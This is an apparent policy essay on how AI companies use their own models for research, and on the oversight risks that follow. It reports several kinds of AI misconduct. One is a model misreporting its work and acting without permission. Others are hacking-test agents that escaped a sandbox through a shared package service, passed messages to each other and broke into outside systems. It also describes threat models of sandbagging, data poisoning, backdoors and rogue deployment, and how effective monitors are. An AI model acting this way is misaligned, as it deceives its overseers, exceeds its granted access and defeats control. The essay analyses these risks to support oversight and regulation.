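OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, a capability that a company in a race would want to sell. In late September, OpenAI dropped the release because its researchers had found problems in testing.

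*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had got worse in two ways. It was more deceptive, and didn't always tell users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Both faults affect review, because a reviewer relies partly on the agent's account of its work and can't refuse permission if the agent doesn't ask for it.

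After tests found a problem, a company with strong rivals gave up a launch that was days or weeks away. The decision is good evidence that competition does not always determine what companies do.

The delay is weaker evidence than it might seem, though, because OpenAI had less to lose than usual by being cautious. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its work, so the faults also made the model a worse product. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, and its rivals had just endorsed a slower pace. Beaumont (2026) noted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. In the terms of the race model, OpenAI had reason to expect the other teams to be more cautious and a visible failure to be unusually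 damaging.

The decision also concerned public release. Customers notice when a product is missing, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company's staff have stopped checking what their agents do. A company might therefore hold back a launch and still review its internal agents less each month.

### Telling competition from usefulness

When agents work well, people have a reason to check them less, even without competition. Anyone trying to show that competition caused a particular cut in review would need to rule out this simpler explanation.

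Comparing organizations would help separate the effect of rivalry from that of the agents' usefulness. If university groups and companies with no close rivals cut review as quickly as the leading AI companies when they adopt the same agents, usefulness is probably enough to explain the cuts. The Claude Code figures suggest this for review of individual commands. If the leading companies cut review more or earlier, rivalry becomes a better explanation, though differences in skill and in the scale of the work could also explain the gap.

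The timing of cuts to review would be better evidence of why companies make them. If companies cut review because agents are useful, they should do so when an agent improves, and most of all for short, frequent experiments. Competition should lead them to cut it when a rival announces a model or a launch date approaches, even if the agents are no better than a month earlier. Under competition, they might also cut review of long training runs, which an unhurried company would have little reason to leave unreviewed. A memo showing that managers dropped a check to match a rival's launch would be stronger evidence still.

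Anthropic's 14-day wait could become a test of this kind. If Anthropic keeps the wait short because it fears rivals, it can be expected to lengthen it once other companies adopt their own. If the wait stays at 14 days anyway, the company more likely finds each new model too useful to leave idle.

Most of this requires records that companies keep private. IFP wants them to publish how often people review or step in for each type of task. Those figures would be enough for a start if they were dated, so that outsiders could compare them with the launches.

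## Risks of using AI researchers inside the company that built them

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that developed it, before or without a public release. An AI researcher works mostly in that setting, close to the company's clusters, code and training data.

### The company as first user

A company has good reason to be the first user of its own best model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that human AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers in these companies, so a model that can do part of their job is very useful internally. Stix and colleagues expect internal use to widen the lead of companies that are already ahead, and think companies may release less to the public to gain an advantage over rivals.

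Anthropic had been using Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks when it announced the model in April 2026. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Some models may never be released. Axios reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that in August Anthropic had an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, and no plan to release it.

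According to Kwon and Casper, internal use of AI models differs from public use in configuration, access and purpose. Companies train their public models to refuse harmful requests and add filters. Their own staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because refusals hinder research. Customers reach the model through a metered interface that logs each request, while an employee may be able to rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to other AI systems. Customers use the model for their own business, whereas the company can use it to help design the next one. The same weights can therefore carry quite different risks inside and outside the company.

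In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic explains why it expects a substantial share of the worst risk from its models to come from its own use of them. The concern is sabotage, meaning that a model uses its access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. A model gets powerful permissions earliest inside the company, where it also has large amounts of computing power within reach. Questions about its own survival are also most likely to come up there, and any damage it does can affect the future of AI development.

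The likelihood of serious harm depends on how much work people hand over to the models. Anthropic thought such harm very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people always reviewed and revised their output. It thought harm "highly plausible" if models routinely did large technical jobs with as little supervision as a senior engineer gets, though the models' goals and the monitoring would also matter. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April, it softened the second judgement and wrote only that harm would be more likely under those conditions, although the new model was more capable and worked more independently.

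Experts disagree about how close companies will come to that second case. At a workshop on automated AI research held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, some participants expected AI to take over nearly all of the work and speed it up enormously. Others expected the gains to slow and then level off because of bottlenecks. CSET traced the disagreement to different assumptions about how AI research works, and warned that new evidence might not settle it. For example, people who think agents mainly need more skill at carrying out ideas will expect the next models to overcome the poor results on InnovationEval, while people who think original research takes an ability that agents lack will see the same results as a limit.

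### From access to harm

An AI that does safety research can spoil it in small ways. To keep people from finding its faults, it could write slightly buggy code, report false data or spend days on unpromising ideas, a little more often than an honest model would by mistake. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Each act is easy, but the model would have to sandbag very often to affect the research, and not so often that someone noticed how much better it was at other work.

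In February, Anthropic thought selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a given experiment or safeguard, because people still took part in every critical piece of research. But with a fourfold delay, a safeguard planned for three months would take a year, and the model it was meant for might arrive first. Anthropic also expected human participation to provide less protection as agents took over more safety research.

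A model could also sabotage research at a few important moments, for example by planting a bug that reverses the result of a key experiment. Researchers who watch its commands have a fair chance of catching that. Anthropic expected monitoring to work less well when Claude suggests hypotheses or interprets results. A text-only researcher would do those tasks, so confining it to text gives little protection against bad advice.

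Flawed research by agents is already common, as the invented results in ResearchArena's papers show. Deliberate sabotage of a company's safety research is still only a prediction. An accidental error can mislead people as badly as a deliberate one, but accidents, unlike sabotage, wouldn't be concentrated in the experiments with the greatest consequences for the model.

The second risk is that an agent with access to a cluster can submit jobs nobody asked for. The serious version is what Anthropic calls a persistent rogue internal deployment, in which copies of a model keep running on the company's own machines without permission. This might suit a model with its own aims better than escaping, since the weights and the chips are already there. Anthropic considered its monitoring only a weak defence against such a deployment, and relied more on it being difficult to carry out and on Claude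 being unlikely to try. METR studied the same danger in February and March, in a pilot exercise with the help of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which led to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Agents have already used computing systems in unauthorised ways, but a lasting hidden deployment in pursuit of a model's own goals is a projection. During training, Mythos Preview sometimes responded to an obstacle by widening its access within its computing environment. Anthropic found no clear case of deceptive or very surprising behaviour that wasn't roughly aimed at finishing the task. The OpenAI agents that posted messages through a package store also used a company system in a way nobody had approved.

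Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code and generates training data, so each model already helps shape the next. A hostile model could try to pass on its goals by poisoning that data. It would need enough bad examples to change its successor, but each would have to look innocent, and it would have to avoid producing enough suspicious ones to prompt an investigation. In February, Anthropic doubted that very subtle poisoning could do acute harm, because ordinary training data would outweigh it, but said its understanding of the subject was somewhat immature.

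A model could also sabotage the code by planting a backdoor, a hidden weakness that a later model could exploit. The later model would have to find it more easily than people can, but a model capable enough to easily find what people had missed might not need the backdoor. Anthropic also reviews security-related code more closely, which makes a backdoor harder to plant where it would be most useful.

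Mistakes are a more immediate worry than deliberate sabotage. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic searched its training tasks for ones that would reward bad behaviour. It found and fixed many, but missed some and trained the model on them. If AI researchers write and check more of these tasks, their blind spots could carry over from one model to the next by accident.

The system itself could also be stolen or misused. An outsider might steal the weights, or the model might copy them out itself. An employee could use a helpful-only version, which would comply with harmful requests, to cause harm. Kwon and Casper add that an employee could also do this by accident, through badly written instructions. In February, Anthropic thought it would probably detect a model that tried to copy itself out.

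Most evidence about theft and misuse comes from people deliberately looking for weaknesses. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recounts that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. His tests don't show how likely a thief or a model is to find these vulnerabilities.

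The last risk is that automated researchers who do exactly as they are told give a great deal of power to the few people who direct them. Stix and colleagues worry that very fast progress inside one company could give it power that outsiders neither notice nor restrain, and that this could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly. Human staff can check their employer's power by objecting, resigning or talking to a regulator. A company loses much of that check if it replaces most of them with obedient agents.

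This scenario is wholly a projection, though Anthropic lists a disrupted balance of power, within and between nations, among the dangers of automated research. Model 2 makes part of it more concrete, because it shows that a company can hold a stronger model than any it sells. Outsiders learned of Model 2 because Anthropic reported it.

### Anthropic's argument that the risk is acceptable

A model does harm only if it tries to and succeeds. Anthropic built its April assessment around those two conditions, which one can write as

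P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt).

Alignment tests, training records and experience with earlier models are relevant to the first factor, and monitoring, security and the limits of the model's skill are relevant to the second.

Part of the argument is that most plans take many steps. Anthropic expects that a handful of clear sabotage attempts would be enough to make it restrict, retrain or withdraw the model. If monitors independently catch each act with probability d, and the plan takes k acts, the chance that none of them is caught is

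(1 − d)ᵏ.

If monitors catch only 5% of acts, a plan that takes 100 acts has a 0.6% chance of escaping notice, compared with 86% for a plan that takes three. This calculation assumes that people recognise a caught act as part of a plan. Sandbagging undermines that assumption because, although it involves many acts, each looks like an ordinary mistake. Anthropic counted monitoring as a weak defence against sandbagging and relied strongly on Claude not wanting to do it.

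Anthropic first made a case of this kind in a 2025 pilot report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined that case. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk.

| Assessment | Main models | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
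| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests on eight claims, several of which distinguish pervasive misalignment, which affects a model's behaviour nearly everywhere, from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic thinks its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from known misalignment and from hidden misalignment that appears only in some contexts. It considers the safeguards only "somewhat likely" to work against misalignment that is both hidden and pervasive. The argument for that worst case therefore depends mainly on no model being misaligned in this way, which Anthropic thinks very likely.

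Anthropic has four kinds of evidence against hidden pervasive misalignment in its current models: how its earlier models behaved, what happened when it designed training to produce misalignment, how it trained the current models, and how they did in alignment tests. It calls such misalignment "somewhat unlikely" based on some of this evidence and "unlikely" based on other parts, and reaches "very unlikely" by combining them. This is reasonable as long as one failure can't undermine several pieces of evidence at once. An ability to hide misalignment might do so, because a model that had it could pass the alignment tests, and so could an earlier model with the same ability. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the first of the eight claims, that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that it may have underestimated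 this capability.

The company has been fairly open about other weaknesses. In February it acknowledged that it hadn't tested its automated monitors end to end. In April it reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It thought these errors were tolerable for Mythos Preview but not for much more capable models. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind because they disclosed alarming things that Anthropic could have kept to itself.

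The August increase came after Claude broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 kept the rating at low and gave the same reason. These incidents happened in evaluations rather than ordinary internal use, so they are indirect evidence about how Claude behaves as a researcher. But the assessments also depend on Anthropic knowing what its models can reach, and Anthropic didn't know this during those tests.

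### What METR accepted and disputed

METR has several times accepted Anthropic's conclusion while disputing how Anthropic reached it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic had argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 automating research in any field and causing a catastrophe was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the survey had a small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing, and that earlier work had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

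METR's larger objection was that Anthropic's argument addressed whether the model could fully automate research, when AI could speed research up a great deal before that point and the speed-up could be dangerous on its own. This seems right, because a company whose staff can't keep up with their agents has a problem even if people still do a tenth of the work.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It eventually agreed because of evidence from after Opus 4.6's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. A lack of public reports is evidence only for models that the public can use. Nobody outside the company could have noticed what Model 2 did or failed to do, and the same was true of Mythos Preview during its first six weeks.

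The value of a review depends heavily on what the reviewer may see. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it but did neither, and METR didn't change its conclusions during that process.

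For the next review, in November, Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data. Anthropic could remove only non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed any. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

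That is hard to reconcile with the September system card, in which Anthropic described the newer Mythos 5.1 as speeding up research in line with current trends and cited METR's tests of the model in support. Both organisations still call the risk low, but they disagree about whether an early warning has come. METR saw more of the company's own data before answering.

Preparing for an outside review by METR also helped Anthropic find a break-in it had missed. Its July search of test records had found three. In August, while collecting records for the review, it found tests with internet access that the search had overlooked, and one contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed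 the 9.2 million that the scan flagged and found no other case as serious.

### What the law reaches

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act followed in December. Both directly address developers' internal use of their models, and Kwon and Casper found the two laws' provisions on this nearly identical. A large developer must describe how it assesses catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must review these assessments before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company, and it must send the state a confidential summary of its internal risk assessments every quarter.

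Neither law defines "extensively". A company's use of a model can grow from a few experiments to much of its research with no clear day on which extensive use began. The company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to report. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools daily throughout February. By March it may be a very different system, although no single change was large enough to report. Quarterly summaries are about thirteen weeks apart, so a model like Mythos Preview could be used inside the company for six weeks between one summary and the next.

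The summaries don't include the underlying test results, and neither law gives the state a way to check them. The two differ in their other sources of information:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Time if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Developers must register | No | Yes, every two years |
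| Protects whistleblowers | Yes, staff who handle critical safety risks | No |

New York therefore has a list of companies to watch, while California is more likely to hear from their employees. Neither state automatically learns which internal systems a company has. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators ask for code, training data and even weights. But they would have to know which company to ask, and the bill bans non-compliant deployment only when a system leaves the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site.

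The law is less clear in Europe. On a narrow reading, the EU AI Act regulates products, so it doesn't cover a model that never reaches the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a system on the market or into service, and Article 2(6) excludes systems built and used solely for scientific research. An AI company could argue that one or both exclusions cover its automated researcher.

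The contrary reading relies on the Act's definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for the company's "own use". On this reading, an automated researcher that already does the company's work is in service, so the exclusion for earlier development no longer covers it. Kwon and Casper also think the scientific exemption shouldn't cover AI that speeds up commercial model development. For general-purpose models, they cite Recital 97, which treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Using a model internally nearly always involves building such a system.

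Pistillo examines these arguments at length and still considers the question open. He adds that the Act could also apply to a company that uses AI systems and has a place of business in the EU, or when someone in the EU uses a system's output. These provisions could matter for an American company that runs its agents only in the United States, though much would depend on what counts as using an AI researcher's output.

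The broad reading is more convincing, because the narrow one makes "own use" nearly redundant. But even the broad reading would leave gaps. The Act's code of practice requires detailed reports on a model when a company places it on the market. For systems used only internally, Kwon and Casper expect European regulators to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents.

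### Disclosure and audits

Charnock and colleagues try to specify what companies should report. They count any model that does important work on a company's AI research or infrastructure as internally deployed, even if customers can use it too. This is a sensible change, since reporting would otherwise stop covering a model such as Opus 4.6 on the day of its release, even though the company kept using it for the same work.

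The questions from Charnock and colleagues cover a model's capabilities, its use, the safeguards around it and the company's rules. Two questions about use are especially relevant to confinement: how long agents usually run without a person steering them, from seconds to days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The answers would show fairly directly how far a company had moved away from confining models to text that people read first. Charnock and colleagues also ask whether the company has tried to make its models fool their monitors, and which uses it forbids.

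Disclosing details of the safeguards could help a thief, or a misaligned model, get around them. News that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research could also push rivals to do the same, which is the effect that information has in the race model. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish only broad summaries and give sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders. To limit the work of testing, companies could report scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

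Stix and colleagues propose that companies go beyond disclosure and set conditions before internal use begins. A company would first test a model for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its makers didn't intend. It would limit who may use the model and for what, and set up one body to oversee decisions about internal use and a team to enforce those decisions. Governments would receive safety documents before internal use started and would help plan for emergencies. These conditions would apply when an AI researcher first gets its permissions, whereas a quarterly summary arrives after it has used them.

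The closest thing the United States has to a national requirement is a voluntary agreement. Six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported on 3 December. The deadline implements an accord signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start before they know what standard to apply. METR's two autumn reviews suggest that the companies' contracts with the auditors they hire will matter a good deal, especially whether an auditor can see non-public data and publish an unwelcome conclusion.

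## OpenAI's restrictions of summer 2026 and their cost

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew access that it had given its agents for ordinary practical reasons. It later published some figures on how this affected its research. Such figures are rare, so the episode is good evidence of how much a company sets back its research when it restricts access it has already granted.

### A package service as a compromise

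OpenAI trained and tested its agents in containers, isolated environments that it created new for each run. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, it wanted each agent to have a usable computer, with a command line, Python, sometimes a browser, and a way to install software. It controlled separately what each container could reach over the network. Some tasks had no internet access, while others could fetch web pages through a service that applied central rules.

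Installing software was awkward under these restrictions because packages come from public registries on the internet. OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package manager made by JFrog, which fetched packages for the agents so that they didn't have to contact public registries themselves. This also made installation more reliable. Many workloads shared one credential for the service. OpenAI intended most agents to work alone, though it gave some of them tools for delegating work to each other.

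OpenAI describes these controls as a balance between security and utility, given what it then knew about the threat. The compromise was reasonable because so much research code needs outside packages. But many sandboxes could reach the package service, which could reach the internet, so the isolation of all those agents depended on the security of one shared program.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped this isolation. They entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

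### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI staff had noticed signs of trouble well before that. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through the package service and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to a hacking evaluation and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

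A week later the service failed because the agents had overloaded it. Responders investigating on 5 July found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents had found a new way to leave each other messages and another route to the internet.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the people leading the July response didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. So they treated the failure as a security problem, fixed the flaws and let the same models back in. Someone who had seen both the May observations and the June alert might have asked why the models kept doing this. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security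 incident, which probably helps explain why nobody connected the observations with the alert.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. That seems fair, because the evaluation continued even though responders had a mostly correct picture of what the agents were doing by 27 June. The signs in May were less clear at the time than they look in hindsight.

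Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the evaluations after an alert about unusual use of credentials. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. The main intrusion had ended a week earlier. Also on 20 July, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, and the next day it made its involvement public.

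Outsiders have checked only part of this account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices investigating events between 26 June and 13 July. That period excludes the takeover of the research cluster and all of OpenAI's response, so the evidence on the response and its cost comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company did disclose the decision of 27 June, which does not reflect well on it.

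### The response and its price

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company first paused all use of its frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It restored a narrower way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety.

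The largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold for longer. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, more than five weeks after closing the container service, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

A company can't fully withdraw a model's access until it knows everywhere the model is running. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal research model behind most of the intrusion, and of other models derived from it. Four days later, it found one more saved version from the same family still in light use.

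The new requirements changed most parts of the original design:

| | Before the incident | Under the new requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | A container for each run | Sandboxes built on virtual machines, for high-risk or untrusted code |
| Software packages | A shared service, which many workloads used with the same credential | OpenAI removed Artifactory from the container service |
| Internet | Rules varied by task | High-risk work has no direct or indirect access, except to a cached service that specific tasks need |
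| Monitoring of models' reasoning | Many frontier training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these evaluations | All reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so; for Astra-class models, all use with tools |
| Most serious alerts | On-call staff judged whether a run should stop | Staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false |

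The last change may matter most, because staff now need a reason to let an evaluation continue, rather than a reason to stop it as they did in June. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. An alert had also already reached people on 27 June, and better detection would have helped little if the on-call staff had made the same decision again.

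An hour could still pass between a monitor detecting something and a person stopping it, because OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes and allows another 30 for the decision. Claude's harmful package reached 15 systems in about an hour. OpenAI has since shortened parts of the process. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research workload in which a model produces output and can halt the output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. If the system fails, the models stop too. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now also trains models in environments without internet access and stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online.

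Unlike the two-week pause, monitoring takes up resources for as long as it continues. OpenAI estimates that it uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output, though the share varies a lot between workloads. With a fixed supply of chips, a company that monitors at this level can run about 17% less agent work, since 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83. That reduction is substantial, but far smaller than the ninefold delay that next-day human approval caused for one-hour experiments in the delay model.

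OpenAI gives no total for the rest, saying only that the work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The delays also affected safety research, which needs much of the same access to machines. OpenAI sensibly moved safety and alignment workloads to the new environments first, but many of its experiments had to wait for engineers to adapt them.

OpenAI was also alone in accepting this disadvantage. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic had just said it needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Any loss of customers seems to have been small, though. By 11 September OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, and use was so heavy that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI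 seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A research delay could still hurt OpenAI when it releases the models that the research was for.

OpenAI told reporters in August that it introduced its new safeguards partly because of the Hugging Face break-in and partly because it had meanwhile become worried about what Astra could do, so the break-in can't account for all of these drawbacks.

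OpenAI paused training again in September, after agents escaped a sandbox and probed government websites, according to Ruiz's newsletter *Did OpenAI lose control?* Either the August restrictions didn't stop those agents, or OpenAI took weeks to discover an older escape. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published the same month, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It says this would ideally be a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI considers that a distant goal for AI.

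### Where the computing power went

On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra. Roughly, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the finding the next day, along with tighter limits on Astra's network access, tools and test environments. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new standard. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

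OpenAI later reported that the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the following week, while those allocated to reinforcement learning on other models rose by 17.2%. The rise made up for about 85% of the fall.

These three figures are enough to work out roughly how large the change was. If A is the Astra-class allocation before the limits and B is the allocation to all other models, then

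0.172 × B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A,

which gives B ≈ 2.9 × A. Astra-class models therefore had about a quarter of the GPUs before the limits and about a tenth afterwards, while the total fell by only about 2%.

OpenAI interprets this as substitution, in which researchers who could no longer use the GPUs for Astra ran other experiments on them. Staff described doing this. OpenAI concludes that any discussion of slowing AI down should also cover what happens to the computing power that a limit frees up. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* adds that the figures measure how much a safety restriction achieves inside a single company that wanted it to work. A company that resented the restriction would presumably find other uses for its chips at least as quickly.

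The limit helped reduce the risk that Astra might break into something, because less Astra work was running and what remained had to meet stricter security rules. It probably did little to address the worry that AI research is moving too fast for people to supervise. The chips kept running experiments, and what researchers learn on other models may later be useful for Astra.

Substitution also reduces how much research a company loses when one model is limited, which should make companies more willing to accept the limit. Suppose an hour of GPU time on another model is worth 80% as much to researchers as an hour on Astra. If they can reuse 85% of the hours taken from Astra, they keep 0.85 × 0.8 = 68% of the value of those hours. The company then loses about a third of what the fall in Astra's allocation suggests.

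Experiments moved from Astra to weaker models still need supervision, because some of those models are still capable of serious harm. OpenAI considers Astra a much stronger hacker than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on Sol and a research model of about the same size. OpenAI's monitoring rules for the weaker models are also less strict.

By contrast, OpenAI says that reinforcement learning fell sharply after the container service closed on 20 July, while teams rebuilt their workflows. This was presumably because every model that trained through the service lost it at once and researchers had nothing similar to switch to. To slow research as a whole, a company or regulator would do better to limit a shared service or total computing power than a single model.

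One week at one company is weak evidence for any of this. The week was also an unusual baseline, because most Astra-class experiments between 20 July and 6 August tested the new safeguards. Some of the later fall may reflect the end of those tests. The number of GPUs in use is a poor measure of how much anyone learned from them.

### From hacking tests to research

The incident doesn't show how often an AI research assistant would break out of its sandbox. OpenAI had told these agents to attack software, and had switched off the safeguards it uses in released products to measure the agents' full ability. Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An agent comparing two training methods has less reason to attack anything, and usually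 has a way to finish its task honestly.

The earliest signs came from ordinary work rather than hacking tests. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on online files it couldn't open. It tried to get around the block on internet access and failed. Four days later, another agent that lacked a protein database it needed left a note in the package service asking others to upload it. AI research is full of missing files and experiments that can't work as planned, so a research agent will often meet the kind of obstacle that led to this behavior. OpenAI calls the July incident an outlier, which may be true of its scale but seems less true of how it began.

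After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it while it works on the same hacking tasks. It found that this rate can drop more than 100-fold when the model runs in the production setup rather than with the shorter, generic instructions that OpenAI uses to test research models. The production setup consists of the software that connects the model to its tools and the standing instructions that customers' agents receive, which tell them to stay within bounds. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary in its technical report.

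This is more reassuring about some research assistants than about the rest of AI research. An OpenAI employee who asks a coding agent to fix an experiment may already be using something close to the production setup, and if not, could easily add the instructions. But OpenAI says its research workloads often lack production safeguards, sometimes on purpose, as in these tests. A model in training also has to practise on many kinds of task before it is built into a finished product.

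Even a 100-fold reduction may leave too many attempts when a company runs thousands of agents. In a later OpenAI test, which used simulated targets and the hardest of the hacking tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time without production safeguards. If the production setup cut that rate 100-fold, to 0.56%, about seven of 1,200 agents would still make an attempt. This is only an illustration, because the 56% rate and the 100-fold reduction come from different tests. In July, agents learned from each other's messages, so a few attempts could have led to many more.

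Astra made no such attempts in the same test. This is a better sign for research than the effect of the production setup, because the effects of training remain when a model runs on a cluster where nobody has added the usual instructions. But the behavior may not last from one version to the next. A few weeks later, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more likely to proceed without permission and use outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

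## Ways to allow experiments and keep the channel narrow

OpenAI restricted its agents after they had misused broad access. A company could instead start with an oracle and add only the access its research needs. Whether this is worth the effort depends partly on how strong the original case for oracles was.

### The case for oracles and the main reply

*In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (Steve Byrnes, 2019) answers the objection that companies will build agents anyway because agents make more money. Byrnes assumes that researchers have solved the technical problem and can build an oracle that gives honest answers, then asks whether it would be useful in a competitive world.

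Byrnes thought people would eventually have to agree on a limit, because somebody will always want to try a more powerful and less safe design. Oracles seemed to him a good limit. They could already help people invent things and think more clearly, and an oracle that proved too weak could advise people on building a better one, or even a safe agent. A rogue employee could easily delete the code that makes an agent ask permission, but would probably have more trouble turning an oracle into an agent. Outside auditors might also be able to check that AIs only "output pixels onto a screen", whereas a limit on an agent's impact would be vague.

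He offered all this with low confidence, and in 2022 he added that the post had errors and no longer reflected his thinking. For AI research, the plan to have a weak oracle advise on its successor is the least convincing part, because the oracle's advice would be untested and people would have to train models to find out whether it was right. The pixel rule is more convincing, and it is easier to audit than any of the designs below.

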